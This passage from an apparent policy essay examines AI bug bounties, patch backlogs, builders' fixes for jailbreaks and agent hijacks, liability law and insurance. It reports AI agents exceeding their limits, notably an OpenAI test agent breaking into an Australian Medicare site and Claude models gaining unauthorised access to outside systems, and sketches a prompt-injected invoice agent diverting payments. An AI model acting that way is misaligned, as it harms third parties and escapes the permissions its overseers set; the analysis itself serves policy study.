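The builders set these limits because a tester and an attacker can make the same request, but the limits don't restrict attackers who have other models. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, in *The Defender’s Window*, acknowledges that other companies have released models with security skills and public weights since OpenAI began restricting its own. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports researchers' complaints that attackers can strip the safeguards from such models while defenders on the Blue tier can't get comparable help. An established firm can get around the limits through a partnership, but a talented newcomer probably can't.

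### How fast the fixes come

Most of the flaws that Anthropic has reported to open-source projects are still unfixed. The May figures below come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures come from Anthropic's latest update.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
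| Still open | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share still open | 94% | 88% |

Between those dates, maintainers fixed about 100 flaws a month and Anthropic reported about 650. At that pace the maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic sent nothing more.

The true backlog is smaller than 4,458, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check and some of them won't describe real flaws, as curl's maintainers found. But outside firms had checked the other 1,862, and even if all 629 patches were for those checked reports, about two thirds of them would still be open. Many of the reports are also recent. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) says about 2,100 were waiting with maintainers in early September, so probably about half of the November total had been waiting for less than two months.

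VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower count of 217 fixes, only 15 of them since September. VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, counted entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed public ledger. Anthropic updates that ledger in occasional batches, which may explain some of the difference. VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, which matters more for the fourth premise. The fixes may have arrived in time, or attackers may never have wanted most of these flaws, in which case fixing them faster would do little for anyone's safety.

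Companies with paid engineers are much better at fixing flaws than volunteers are. Before Glasswing, Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports about the Firefox browser, and Mozilla fixed most of them in a single release. Mozilla has also patched all 81 serious Firefox flaws that OpenAI found with GPT-6 Cyber. Even Linux may be catching up. Its creator, Linus Torvalds, wrote on 8 November that fixes were arriving faster than new reports, which "sounds lovely if true". An AI builder's ability to repair ordinary bugs is closer to Mozilla's than to curl's. OpenAI, for example, had a quarter of its product engineers investigate and fix flaws during an earlier security drive.

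Even so, having spare engineers doesn't guarantee that the backlog will shrink. HackerOne says its customers cut the time to fix critical flaws by about 70% over the past year, yet their backlog of critical flaws grew because testers found flaws faster than customers fixed them. It blames delays in confirming flaws, judging their importance and sending them to the right team. HackerOne sells help with those tasks, but its account matches the earlier stock-and-flow example, in which better detection mostly lengthened the backlog. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October that the credit-rating firm Moody's had found a typical delay of three months in patching flaws that attackers exploit.

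AI can write patches too. OpenAI says its Codex Security tool has marked more than 500,000 findings as fixed, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI wants AI to fix vulnerabilities, not just find them* (2026). Such automatic judgements deserve some caution. The Internet Governance Project describes a test in which the research group Team Atlanta had ten combinations of AI models and tools repair 63 real crashes. Even with the best combination, about a fifth of the patches passed every automatic check but were wrong. Some broke a normal function of the program, and others treated only the symptom, for example by enlarging an overflowing area of memory without correcting the miscalculation that caused the overflow. The 90% repair rate in *BountyBench*, which also relied on automatic checks, may be too high for the same reason.

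Publishing a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. In The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches Daybreak for AI-Powered Vulnerability Detection and Patch Validation* (2026), security researcher Himanshu Anand says AI can turn a patch into a working exploit in 30 minutes. Anthropic's team needed hours and about $2,000 per exploit to do this for recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows, according to the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*. People who install the update late are therefore in more danger after the fix is released than before. AI builders mostly avoid this problem because they can update a model on their own servers for every user at once.

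News of a flaw can do the same damage before there is a patch to install. On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Researchers had found the flaws in audits using OpenAI and Google models, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). News of the flaws had leaked before the release, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit them before they were fixed. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

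Five days after the fixes, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass exploitation. Quick patching and website closures may have prevented it, or the fear may have been exaggerated. Either way, readers lost access to sites that nobody had attacked. A bounty can cause some of the harm it was meant to prevent if it buys a flaw but can't keep it quiet until the fix is ready.

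### How builders fix a model

AI builders have four main ways to respond to a jailbreak or an agent hijack.

A filter is usually the fastest fix because the builder can add one without changing the model. Anthropic had its improved classifier for Fable 5 ready in under three weeks, but it blocked more harmless requests.

Retraining is meant to change how the model itself responds. It takes longer, and the builder has to retest the whole model in case the update has undone earlier gains, as may have happened with Fable 5.1.

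Builders can limit what an agent is allowed to do. If an email agent needs its user's approval to send anything to a new address, an attempt to steal bank statements fails unless the user approves sending them, however cleverly the attacker words the message.

Builders can also ban accounts, which works best alongside a filter. Suppose a filter stops 99% of attempts, each attempt is independent, and the builder bans an account after ten blocked attempts. An attacker with one account has about a 10% chance of getting something through before the ban. With 20 accounts, the chance is about 87%. Bans therefore help more when it is hard to open another account.

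None of these is complete by itself, and builders combine them. OpenAI's *Security on the path to AGI* describes training agents to resist prompt injection, strengthening the infrastructure around them, and monitoring what they do.

A report is worth much more if it leads the builder to block a whole class of attacks. Blocking one wording of a jailbreak does little to stop the others, but Anthropic's switch to a classifier that checks the whole exchange could also stop attacks that nobody had reported.

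Software engineers do something similar when they remove code from an attacker's reach. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* reports that Anthropic used Claude to look for needlessly exposed code in 25 open-source projects. OpenSSH's developers responded with a version of the remote-access program in which people who haven't logged in can no longer reach about 20% of the code. Any undiscovered flaws in that code are now much less dangerous.

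Limiting an agent's permissions has the same advantage, but it makes the agent less useful. If users have to approve 50 actions a day, they may start clicking yes without reading. Limits on actions also don't prevent jailbreaks that produce dangerous text.

Most of these fixes depend on the builder running the model. Anthropic could suspend Fable 5 worldwide because it ran on servers that Anthropic controlled. Once a builder publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can copy them and run the model on their own machines. The builder can't add a filter to those copies, see what people do with them or ban anyone from using them. It can publish a safer version, but people who want the old behaviour will keep the old file, and they can train away the safeguards in the new one. A report on a published model can still help businesses protect their own services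 and help the builder improve the next model, but it can't fix the copies people already have. Paid testing of these models is therefore most useful before release.

### Does finding flaws use them up?

Long before AI could find flaws, security researchers debated whether finding them was worthwhile. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2005), Eric Rescorla doubted that it was. He argued that if a program contains a great many flaws, removing one barely changes an attacker's chances, and the attacker may never have found that one anyway. Meanwhile, publishing the flaw exposes everyone who is slow to patch. Rescorla found no good evidence that the rate of discovery was falling in the four operating systems he studied.

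*Milk or Wine*, a 2006 paper by Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter, found evidence that a system's stock of flaws can shrink as people find and fix them. It examined 15 versions of OpenBSD over seven and a half years. Of the flaws reported in that time, 62% had been in the code since before the study began, and reports of these old flaws became less frequent. The decline was slow, as the old flaws had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years. OpenBSD's developers are also unusually careful, so other software may behave differently. Old flaws still remained in OpenBSD, including a 27-year-old one that an Anthropic model later found.

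The other half of Rescorla's argument depends on how often two people find the same flaw. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), the research organisation RAND studied more than 200 exploits that their owners had kept secret. Outsiders found and disclosed under 1% of the underlying flaws within 90 days, and about 40% over 14 years.

Let *q* be the chance that attackers would have found a flaw for themselves, *H* the harm they would then do, and *D* the harm that publishing the fix causes to people who don't install it. Fixing the flaw is worth

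*qH* − *D*

before counting the cost of the work. Suppose *H* is $5 million and *D* is $100,000. If *q* is 1%, the fix does $50,000 more harm than good. If *q* is 40%, it prevents a net $1.9 million of harm. RAND's rates are only a stand-in for *q*, because they measure public disclosure and attackers don't announce what they find. But they suggest that Rescorla could be right about software that lasts three months and wrong about software that lasts 14 years.

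Many AI models are in the short-lived group. At RAND's rates, most flaws specific to a model like Gemini 4 Argon would disappear with it before anyone else found them. But when a builder fixes a model on its own servers, no users are left with an old copy, so *D* may be close to zero and even a small *q* could justify the fix.

Rediscovery also seems to have become much more common. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that 588 of the 948 Linux flaws OpenAI found were previously unknown, which leaves 360 that somebody else knew about. When OpenAI finished its ten-day analysis, Linux developers had patched 61 of the flaws and people were publicly reporting or discussing another 299, which also makes 360. If those are the same flaws, other people had found about 38% of the flaws OpenAI found, and many of the 61 patches probably did not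 result from OpenAI's work.

Some of them may have been public before OpenAI started, and many other people were searching Linux at the time, so the 38% isn't directly comparable with RAND's figures. But there is other evidence of duplicate discovery. Anand describes ten unrelated researchers finding one bug within six weeks. In Anthropic's ledger, the number of findings marked as duplicates rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November, though some of these may be repeats within Anthropic's own list.

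Keeping a flaw secret therefore gives developers less time to fix it. Jeremy Stanley, an engineer at the Open Infrastructure Foundation, told colleagues he was tempted to assume that anyone could find a flaw that AI had found, and to stop keeping such reports secret while developers prepare a patch. The iTnews article that quotes him, *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*, describes a Linux flaw that was disclosed five days earlier than planned because an outsider had noticed a related flaw in a public code change. The outsider hadn't used AI, so the problem isn't entirely new.

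If attackers and defenders use the same models, *q* rises, so each fix prevents more expected harm and defenders have less time to make it. This answers much of Rescorla's doubt, but only for defenders who can repair quickly. A builder that buys a flaw and leaves it unfixed for six months runs a greater risk than before that someone else will find it.

Defenders who scan a program with one model and fix everything it finds leave little for attackers using the same model. But a better model can find many more flaws, as happened with Linux between July and October. In April, Anthropic expected others to match its restricted model within six to 18 months. At 100 fixes a month, open-source maintainers would clear 600 to 1,800 of their 4,458 open reports in that time.

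Attackers and defenders who rely on the same few models will also miss the same flaws. HackerOne warns that capable attackers will look for these shared blind spots, and argues for paying human testers on that basis. The argument is good, though it also serves HackerOne's business. A tester who thinks differently from the models can find flaws that another automated scan would miss. However, an attacker using those models would miss them too, so *q* may be low.

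Jailbreaks and agent hijacks show less sign of running out. Successful attacks didn't decline during Gray Swan's indirect injection contest, but the models stayed the same throughout, so the contest couldn't show what effect fixing each attack would have had. A fairer test would be to fix what testers found in the first week, have them attack the models again for a second week, and see whether their next success took longer.

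## Who bears the loss from flaws nobody reported

A builder decides how much to spend on finding flaws, but it may bear only a small share of the loss from a flaw it misses. The sixth premise of the argument for a market is that this share is large enough to make builders fund the search.

Suppose an accounting service offers small businesses an AI agent that reads and pays their invoices. The service is the deployer, and its agent runs on a builder's model. No tester has noticed that hidden text in an invoice can make the agent replace a supplier's bank details with someone else's. An attacker sends such invoices to thousands of the service's customers, and the agent makes 350 payments to the attacker, averaging $20,000 each.

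The businesses lose $7 million. The accounting service loses $2 million to investigators' fees, legal fees and customers leaving. Suppliers, who never chose to deal with an AI agent, lose $600,000 because they are paid late. The police and courts spend $200,000 of public money, and the builder spends $200,000 on engineers' time. Other companies whose agents run on the same model stay exposed until someone works out what happened.

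In a hypothetical case, a flaw nobody reported causes $10 million in harm, and the builder bears 2% of it. That fraction is the builder's loss share. A refund, lawsuit or fine could shift some of the loss to the builder.

People with no connection to an AI product can suffer losses too. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler describes a case from Anthropic's July 2026 review of hacking tests. A Claude model uploaded a software package to PyPI, a public library of Python code, and 15 outside systems downloaded it as part of their normal work. One belonged to a security company whose scanner installs new packages to check them for malware. The scanner ran the code, which sent out the company's credentials. The model hadn't targeted any of these systems and had no information about them.

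### How the loss share changes spending

Suppose a breach would cost $100 million in total and has a 20% chance of happening if the builder does no testing. Testing lowers the chance to

0.2*e*^(−*x*)

where *x* is the testing budget in millions of dollars. If the builder's loss share is *s*, it expects to lose 20*se*^(−*x*) million dollars from a breach and to spend *x* million on testing. It keeps adding to the budget until the last dollar of testing saves it exactly one dollar. That happens when

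*x* = ln(20*s*)

If *s* is 5% or less, even the first dollar of testing saves the builder no more than a dollar, so it spends nothing.

| Builder's loss share | Testing budget | Remaining chance of a breach | Builder's expected cost, with testing | Expected loss to everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $3.0 million | 1% | $4.0 million | $0 |
| 20% | $1.4 million | 5% | $2.4 million | $4.0 million |
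| 5% | $0 | 20% | $1.0 million | $19.0 million |

The builder that bears the smallest share of the loss does best, although its choice costs society as a whole five times as much as the choice of the builder that bears all of it. A careful and honest builder could make the same choice, because spending $3 million would reduce its own expected loss by only $950,000.

A bounty may make each dollar of testing more effective. Suppose it doubles the effect, so that the chance of a breach is 0.2*e*^(−2*x*). The builder that bears the whole loss now spends $1.8 million and leaves a 0.5% risk of a breach. The builder that bears 20% spends $1.0 million and leaves a 2.5% risk, and the one that bears 5% spends about $350,000 and leaves a 10% risk.

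The bounty halves the risk in all three cases and leads the third builder to start testing. But that builder still leaves 20 times as much risk as the one that bears the whole loss. A bounty alone can't make up for a builder bearing little of the loss, because the builder also decides how much to spend on the bounty. The builder that bears 20% of the loss even cuts its budget, so it takes part of the improvement as savings.

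A builder sometimes loses more from a flaw than the harm would suggest. Anthropic took Fable 5 offline worldwide for almost three weeks over a jailbreak that it considered a borderline case. A builder that fears another suspension has a strong reason to test for flaws, regardless of its contractual liability.

Bad publicity also pushes builders to pay for security, but only if people hear about the flaw. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that the three companies rewarded testers for finding flaws in their coding agents but didn't publish advisories or assign entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Anthropic added to the security advice in its documentation. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, first dismissed its flaw as a known issue that it couldn't reproduce, then paid $500. Customers still using older versions of these tools might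 never learn that they were exposed. A bounty can therefore reduce both the chance of a breach and this pressure on builders.

### What contracts leave with customers

Builders use contracts to limit what their customers can recover. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* notes that Anthropic's terms disclaim all warranties, including any promise about accuracy, reliability, security or privacy. Software contracts also commonly cap the seller's liability at about a year's fees.

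Suppose the accounting service pays the builder $60,000 a year under a contract with such a cap. Even if the service proves that the builder was at fault for its entire $2 million loss, it recovers at most $60,000, or 3%. The 350 businesses have no contract with the builder. They can complain to the accounting service, which probably caps its own liability too.

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's legal costs and losses. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered business customers indemnities against copyright claims over a model's output. These indemnities raise the builder's share of losses from copyright disputes, but not from hijacked agents.

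The case for caps is reasonable. A builder that sells a model for a few cents per request can't know whether a customer will use it to write birthday cards or to move millions of dollars, and the customer can choose which permissions to give the agent. If builders were liable for everything, they might refuse to serve small businesses or charge them much more. But a cap set at a year's fees depends on what the customer pays, which may have little to do with the damage a flaw can do.

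### What European law puts back

The EU's new Product Liability Directive increases the share of losses that manufacturers bear for some kinds of harm. Member states must apply it from 9 December 2026 (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2853*). It makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products even if they weren't at fault, and it treats AI systems and other software as products. According to the law firm Reed Smith, a failure to provide security updates can count as a defect, and companies can't use contracts to exclude or limit their liability.

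The directive is most useful when a flaw injures someone or destroys their data. EU Reporter's *New liability rules for victims to seek compensation for damages* (2024) lists personal injury, property damage and damage to data as grounds for a claim. Inside Privacy adds that claims can cover psychological harm and property damage of any amount. If an attacker hijacks a home assistant and deletes a family's photographs, the family may have a claim against the builder, even if the builder's terms of service disclaim all liability.

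But the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) allows only individuals to claim, and they can't claim for a purely financial loss or a breach of privacy alone. Nobody in the invoice example could therefore use it to recover stolen money. A person whose agent forwards bank statements to a stranger couldn't claim either, unless that leads to damage the directive covers. Victims may have claims under data-protection or national law, but this directive leaves out much of the harm that hijacked agents are likely to do.

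The directive deals sensibly with flaws that nobody had reported. A manufacturer can escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not enough to discover the defect, though member states can remove that defence. The test is what anyone could have known, so choosing not to look does not help a manufacturer meet it. Given how much researchers have published on prompt injection, a manufacturer would struggle to argue that the general danger was undiscoverable. The manufacturer also remains liable to the victim when an attacker contributed to the damage by exploiting the flaw.

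The claimant still has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, which is hard when the evidence is on the builder's servers. Gibson Dunn's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that the directive therefore introduces duties to disclose evidence. Bounty records could become important here because they might show that the builder had received a report of the flaw and closed it as out of scope.

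The change will take time to reach victims. The law firm Jones Day (2026) found in June that only about a third of member states had published draft bills to put the directive into national law. The directive covers only products that reach the market after 9 December, so models already on sale by then stay under the older rules. Builders replace their models so often that this exception may not matter for long.

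### Reporting duties and American law

The Cyber Resilience Act makes companies report some flaws but doesn't make them compensate anyone. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to give an early warning of any actively exploited vulnerability within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* page confirms that the duty has begun. Most of the Act's other obligations start on 11 December 2027, according to Jones Day, but the reporting duty already covers products sold before then.

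A company's 24 hours to report start only when it becomes aware that a flaw is being exploited, so exploitation it doesn't notice goes unreported. TechTarget explains that the duty also doesn't cover flaws the company patches before anyone exploits them. That exemption rewards a builder that buys a report and fixes the flaw quickly, but it also means the authorities won't hear about most of what a successful bounty finds.

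The Act covers "products with digital elements", a term that fits an installed coding agent better than a chatbot on a website. An online service generally comes under the Act only if it supports such a product. The *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, adds that the duty extends to organisations that look after open-source software, to the extent that they help develop these products.

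Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, which Longpre and colleagues cite as an early example of mandatory incident reporting, covers serious incidents involving high-risk systems, such as tools for screening job applicants. Article 55, which has applied since August 2025, requires builders of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Neither article requires a builder to report a dangerous flaw that hasn't yet led to an incident.

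In the United States, who bears the loss depends largely on whether courts treat a model as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother whose son had died by suicide to proceed with product-liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI. That September the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children. Answering costs the companies money, and any company that has done little testing has to say so, but the inquiry didn't itself compensate anyone.

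These cases concern harm to the person using the chatbot. A supplier who gets paid late because someone else's agent was fooled has a weaker claim, since American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases between parties with no contract. In the United States, builders therefore probably bear the largest share of losses from deaths and injuries among their own users, and the smallest share of strangers' financial losses.

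### Can insurers make builders test?

Insurers could press builders and deployers to test by charging more for badly tested systems or refusing to cover them. Some have instead avoided the risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. Such an exclusion leaves the policyholder to pay for the harm from a flaw. If the accounting service knew its policy excluded AI, it would have more reason to ask the builder for test results before connecting an agent to its customers' bank accounts.

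Other firms sell insurance specifically for AI. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay when an AI system performs worse than an initial assessment predicted. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, ties its cover for AI agents to a standard that calls for outside adversarial testing at least every three months. Some insurers therefore require testing, but none appears to publish a discount for running a bounty.

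Insurance can also weaken the incentive to test. Suppose the builder that bears 20% of a $100 million breach buys full cover at a fixed price. It then gains nothing from its $1.4 million testing budget and may stop testing, which would raise the chance of a breach from 5% to 20%. The insurer can prevent this by checking how much the builder tests and setting the premium to match. If the premium reflects the risk exactly, each dollar of testing saves the builder as much as it did without insurance, so the builder goes back to spending $1.4 million.

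Even this ideal insurer leaves the risk at 5%, because it covers only what the builder would have owed, so the premium leaves out the other $80 million of harm. Insurance can give a builder better information about its own risk and ensure there is money for victims whose claims succeed. But it doesn't raise the loss share unless somebody makes the builder responsible for more of the harm.

### The Medicare breach

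In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending as part of a test. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent lacked the safeguards that public models usually have. After failing to get non-public data from another agency, it turned to the Medicare site and found that the server would carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page without requiring a password.

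The agent read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the agent viewed non-public aggregate statistics.

| Who learned of the breach | Date in 2026 | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
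| OpenAI's security team | By 12 August | 54 |
| Services Australia, which runs the site | 11 September | 84 |
| The prime minister's office | About 19 September | About 92 |
| The public | 24 September | 97 |

OpenAI discovered the incident in a review of past tests, then waited another 29 days before telling Services Australia. It attributed that delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Its email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. Services Australia did not confirm the vulnerability until 15 September.

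Most of the identifiable work fell on the Australian public. Services Australia's analysts worked overnight to check and secure the site, and the government set up a taskforce and ran a rapid review across several agencies. OpenAI paid for its internal review and had to answer questions at a parliamentary inquiry. The Australian Federal Police said it had received no formal report of a crime and hadn't opened an investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The government has since proposed new penalties for AI companies. Neither the government nor OpenAI seems to have published its costs, so nobody can calculate OpenAI's share of the loss.

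Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct implications minor but the incident completely unacceptable. OpenAI can fairly point out that the weakness was in the government's website and that a malicious attacker could have found it too. Albanese said the investigation would look at why government systems had failed to detect the breach, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports. Australia eventually received a free, unsolicited vulnerability report, 12 weeks late.

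A bounty on OpenAI's products probably wouldn't have prevented this. Outside testers couldn't examine an internal agent, so they had no chance to report that it might attack websites when it couldn't find an answer. The new European reporting duty wouldn't have applied to OpenAI, even if the breach had happened in Europe after September, because the exploited flaw was in the agency's software and OpenAI wasn't its manufacturer.

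Some victims might never learn who broke into their systems unless the builder tells them. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and identified three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's live systems. If Anthropic hadn't checked its records, those organisations might have blamed any resulting harm on someone else, or never discovered it. When victims don't know whom to sue, the builder may bear none of the loss, whatever the liability rules.

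### What testers stand to lose

Testers can also bear losses that a builder avoids, such as hours spent on searches that earn little or nothing. Some of these losses are predictable under Anthropic's security bounty, which treats flaws in research previews and beta products as less important during the products' first month, when testing might do the most good. Testers may get $100, at Anthropic's discretion, if a report only leads Anthropic to describe a risk in its documentation or if Anthropic passes the flaw to another company to fix.

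The last of these rules discourages testers from looking for flaws in the connections between companies' systems. A tester who spends 40 hours tracing a leak through a supplier's software might earn $2.50 an hour, however many customer records the leak exposed. Anthropic has some reason to think the supplier should pay, but Anthropic chose the supplier, and many suppliers don't offer bounties.

A builder can also close a tester's account. In January 2024 the artist Reid Southen and the AI researcher Gary Marcus reported in IEEE Spectrum that the image generator Midjourney had produced near-copies of film stills. Midjourney banned Southen while he was investigating this, and he lost his subscription money. For a tester who also uses a model for paid work, losing access could cost far more than most bounties pay.

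Legal action is a rarer but more serious risk. Whether testing breaks computer-crime laws generally depends on permission, and testers often can't tell exactly where theirs ends. In 2022 the US Department of Justice said it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. CyberScoop reports that the policy helps security testers but doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. For example, getting a chatbot to give racist hiring advice may not count as security research under the department's definition. The policy also doesn't stop companies from suing or bind prosecutors in other countries.

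A tester who shows that an image generator can produce child sexual abuse material may commit a crime by making or keeping the proof, whatever the purpose. Of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared, only one gave guidance on such material and only three allowed anonymous reports. A careful tester might reasonably decide not to investigate, so this flaw, one of the worst a model can have, may also be one of the least likely to reach the builder through a bounty.

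### Safe harbour

Safe harbour addresses some of these risks. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (March 2024), Longpre and another group of colleagues proposed extending it beyond ordinary security research. They argued that AI companies' terms of service, and their enforcement, discouraged people from looking for dangerous behaviour in models.

Their proposal combined a legal promise not to sue over good-faith research that followed established disclosure rules with technical protection against account suspension. The technical protection is harder to provide, because a tester asking a model for nerve-agent recipes looks the same as a would-be poisoner. They suggested letting trusted outside bodies, such as universities, vouch for researchers in advance, and creating an independent way to appeal suspensions so that companies wouldn't be the only ones deciding whether to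 suspend their critics.

Companies have adopted more of the legal part than the technical part. HackerOne launched a standard Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor in January 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). It covers tests of unexpected AI behaviour as well as security flaws. Companies that adopt it show a banner on their HackerOne page and promise not to take legal action against authorised research, and to support researchers if a third party does. The promise of support is valuable because AI products depend on many other companies' software.

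The framework is voluntary. HackerOne lists Anthropic's closed disclosure programme as covered by the platform's older, standard safe harbour. In its record for the new bounty, the fields for both the standard and the AI safe harbours are empty. This may not mean much, since the bounty has its own safe harbour clause.

The clause does not address account suspensions or support for a tester sued by someone else. It applies only if Anthropic decides, in its "sole determination", that the tester acted in good faith. Anthropic says it will generally presume good faith when people follow the rules, and a company needs some way to exclude an extortionist who claims to be doing research. Still, the company judges the tester's good faith when it may be most embarrassed by what the tester found.

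Safe harbour also doesn't help a tester who wants to examine a company that hasn't offered it. More than a third of the AI companies that Piao and colleagues studied had no public way to report a flaw, let alone a promise not to sue.

### Anthropic and Cathedral

A dispute in October 2026 showed how much can depend on how these rules are interpreted. Cathedral, a security start-up founded by former staff of the US government's cost-cutting agency DOGE, used AI agents to get into Anthropic's business systems. Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, reports that the agents entered through third-party software. Cathedral submitted its findings through Anthropic's bounty in early October. It also notified the software's makers, which it has not publicly named.

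Cathedral says its agents needed less than 12 hours to find routes to meeting transcripts, salary information, job offers and internal Slack messages, including discussions of Anthropic's most advanced models. According to the business site Inc. Russia, which summarised The Washington Post's report on the dispute, Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice. Cathedral presented the result as a warning that weaknesses in ordinary business software can compromise even the most advanced companies.

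Anthropic described a narrower breach. It said Cathedral had reached a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems, which held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. Cathedral didn't get customers' conversations, source code or model weights. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. Anthropic also said that Cathedral's researchers had tried for several days to break into Anthropic's own software and failed before they turned to software from its suppliers.

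The two companies disagree about whether Cathedral followed the bounty's rules. Anthropic says Cathedral broke them by not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems, and that it exaggerated the consequences for national security. The rules require testers to do only what is needed to prove a flaw, keep none of the data and report any data they access by accident. Reading one salary record could be enough to prove that a route to salaries exists, so reading hundreds would be hard to justify. Neither company has published a full log of the agents' activity, so outsiders can't tell whose account is more accurate.

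Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had reason to make the breach sound small. Cathedral, which has contracts with three federal agencies, sells cybersecurity services, so it gains from making the breach sound serious. Alex Stamos, who now heads information security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings and called them serious. He thought Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

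Anthropic took the affected services offline until the suppliers confirmed that they had fixed the flaws. It found no sign that anyone else had exploited them. By that account the bounty worked, because it led to fixes for flaws that could have exposed many other companies using the same software. Yet under Anthropic's rules, reporting a flaw that someone else fixes may earn only $100, and it is not publicly known whether Cathedral received anything.

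Cathedral can afford that because investors have put $160 million into it and value it at $1.4 billion. It can pay lawyers, and it may gain far more from the publicity than from any reward. A freelancer who found the same route would have faced the same accusation with much less protection. Anthropic's promise not to sue wouldn't have bound the suppliers whose software the freelancer broke into, and there are no reports that those suppliers had agreed to the test.

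## Ways to tie payment to risk

In an ordinary bounty, the builder sets the price, writes the rules and judges each report. Its payments may therefore have little to do with the harm a flaw could cause, as with the $100 a tester may get for a flaw in a supplier's software. Economists and security researchers have proposed ways to take some of these powers away from the builder, but AI builders have tried few of them in full.

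### Rewards that rise until someone claims them

A builder doesn't know in advance what a flaw costs to find, so any fixed reward is a guess. *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) proposed starting with a low reward and raising it until someone claims it. Customers could also use the claimed reward as a rough estimate of what it costs to break the system. *Bug Auctions* (Ozment, 2004) developed the idea as an auction with one buyer and many sellers.

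In Ozment's example, the reward starts at $100 and, judging by his arithmetic, rises by $1 an hour. Whoever reports a security flaw gets the current reward, and the reward then resets to $100. After 14 days without a report, the reward has reached $436, and the company decides the product is ready to release.

When a reward rises over time, a tester who would have accepted $150 can wait for $400, but a rival may find the same flaw and claim the money first. That threat keeps the price down. The threat is weaker when very few people can break the product, as may be true of the best-defended models, because someone who finds a jailbreak can then wait with little risk. A rising reward supports the premise that payment leads outsiders to report flaws, because it eventually reaches the price a reluctant expert wants. Waiting does little harm before release but leaves users exposed afterwards.

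The builder can also work out its maximum bill. If the reward starts at $10,000 and rises by $10,000 a month, and testers report six flaws in a year, the builder pays at most $180,000 ($60,000 in starting rewards and $120,000 in increases), however the reports are spaced.

Both sides of the market can cheat. A tester can report a flaw and then sell it to attackers, who can use it until it is fixed. An engineer can plant a bug for a friend to find. The builder can reset an expensive reward by having an accomplice report a flaw the builder already knew about. Ozment suggests withholding part of the payment if attackers exploit the flaw before it is fixed, and having a trusted third party hold the prize money. He admits that these measures don't fully solve the problem.

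Schechter also wanted builders to buy flaws in competitors' products to prove that those products were cheaper to break. The third party would keep the details from the competitor, so the buyer wouldn't be paying for the competitor's repairs. This might be good marketing, but it would leave the competitor's customers using a product with a known flaw.

There is no known full trial of a rising reward for AI flaws. OpenAI doubled its reward for a biological jailbreak in July 2026, but that was a single increase at a time it chose. The flaw auctions people have tried were the opposite kind, with many buyers bidding for one flaw, and the highest bidder may well be the one who least wants it fixed. The Register (2005) reported on a researcher who tried to sell a flaw in Microsoft Excel this way, and Vaas (2007), in *Bug Brokers*, described a Swiss auction site called Wabisabilabi. Critics complained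 that nobody knew who ran the site and that it sold flaws instead of getting them fixed.

### A prize that must survive before release

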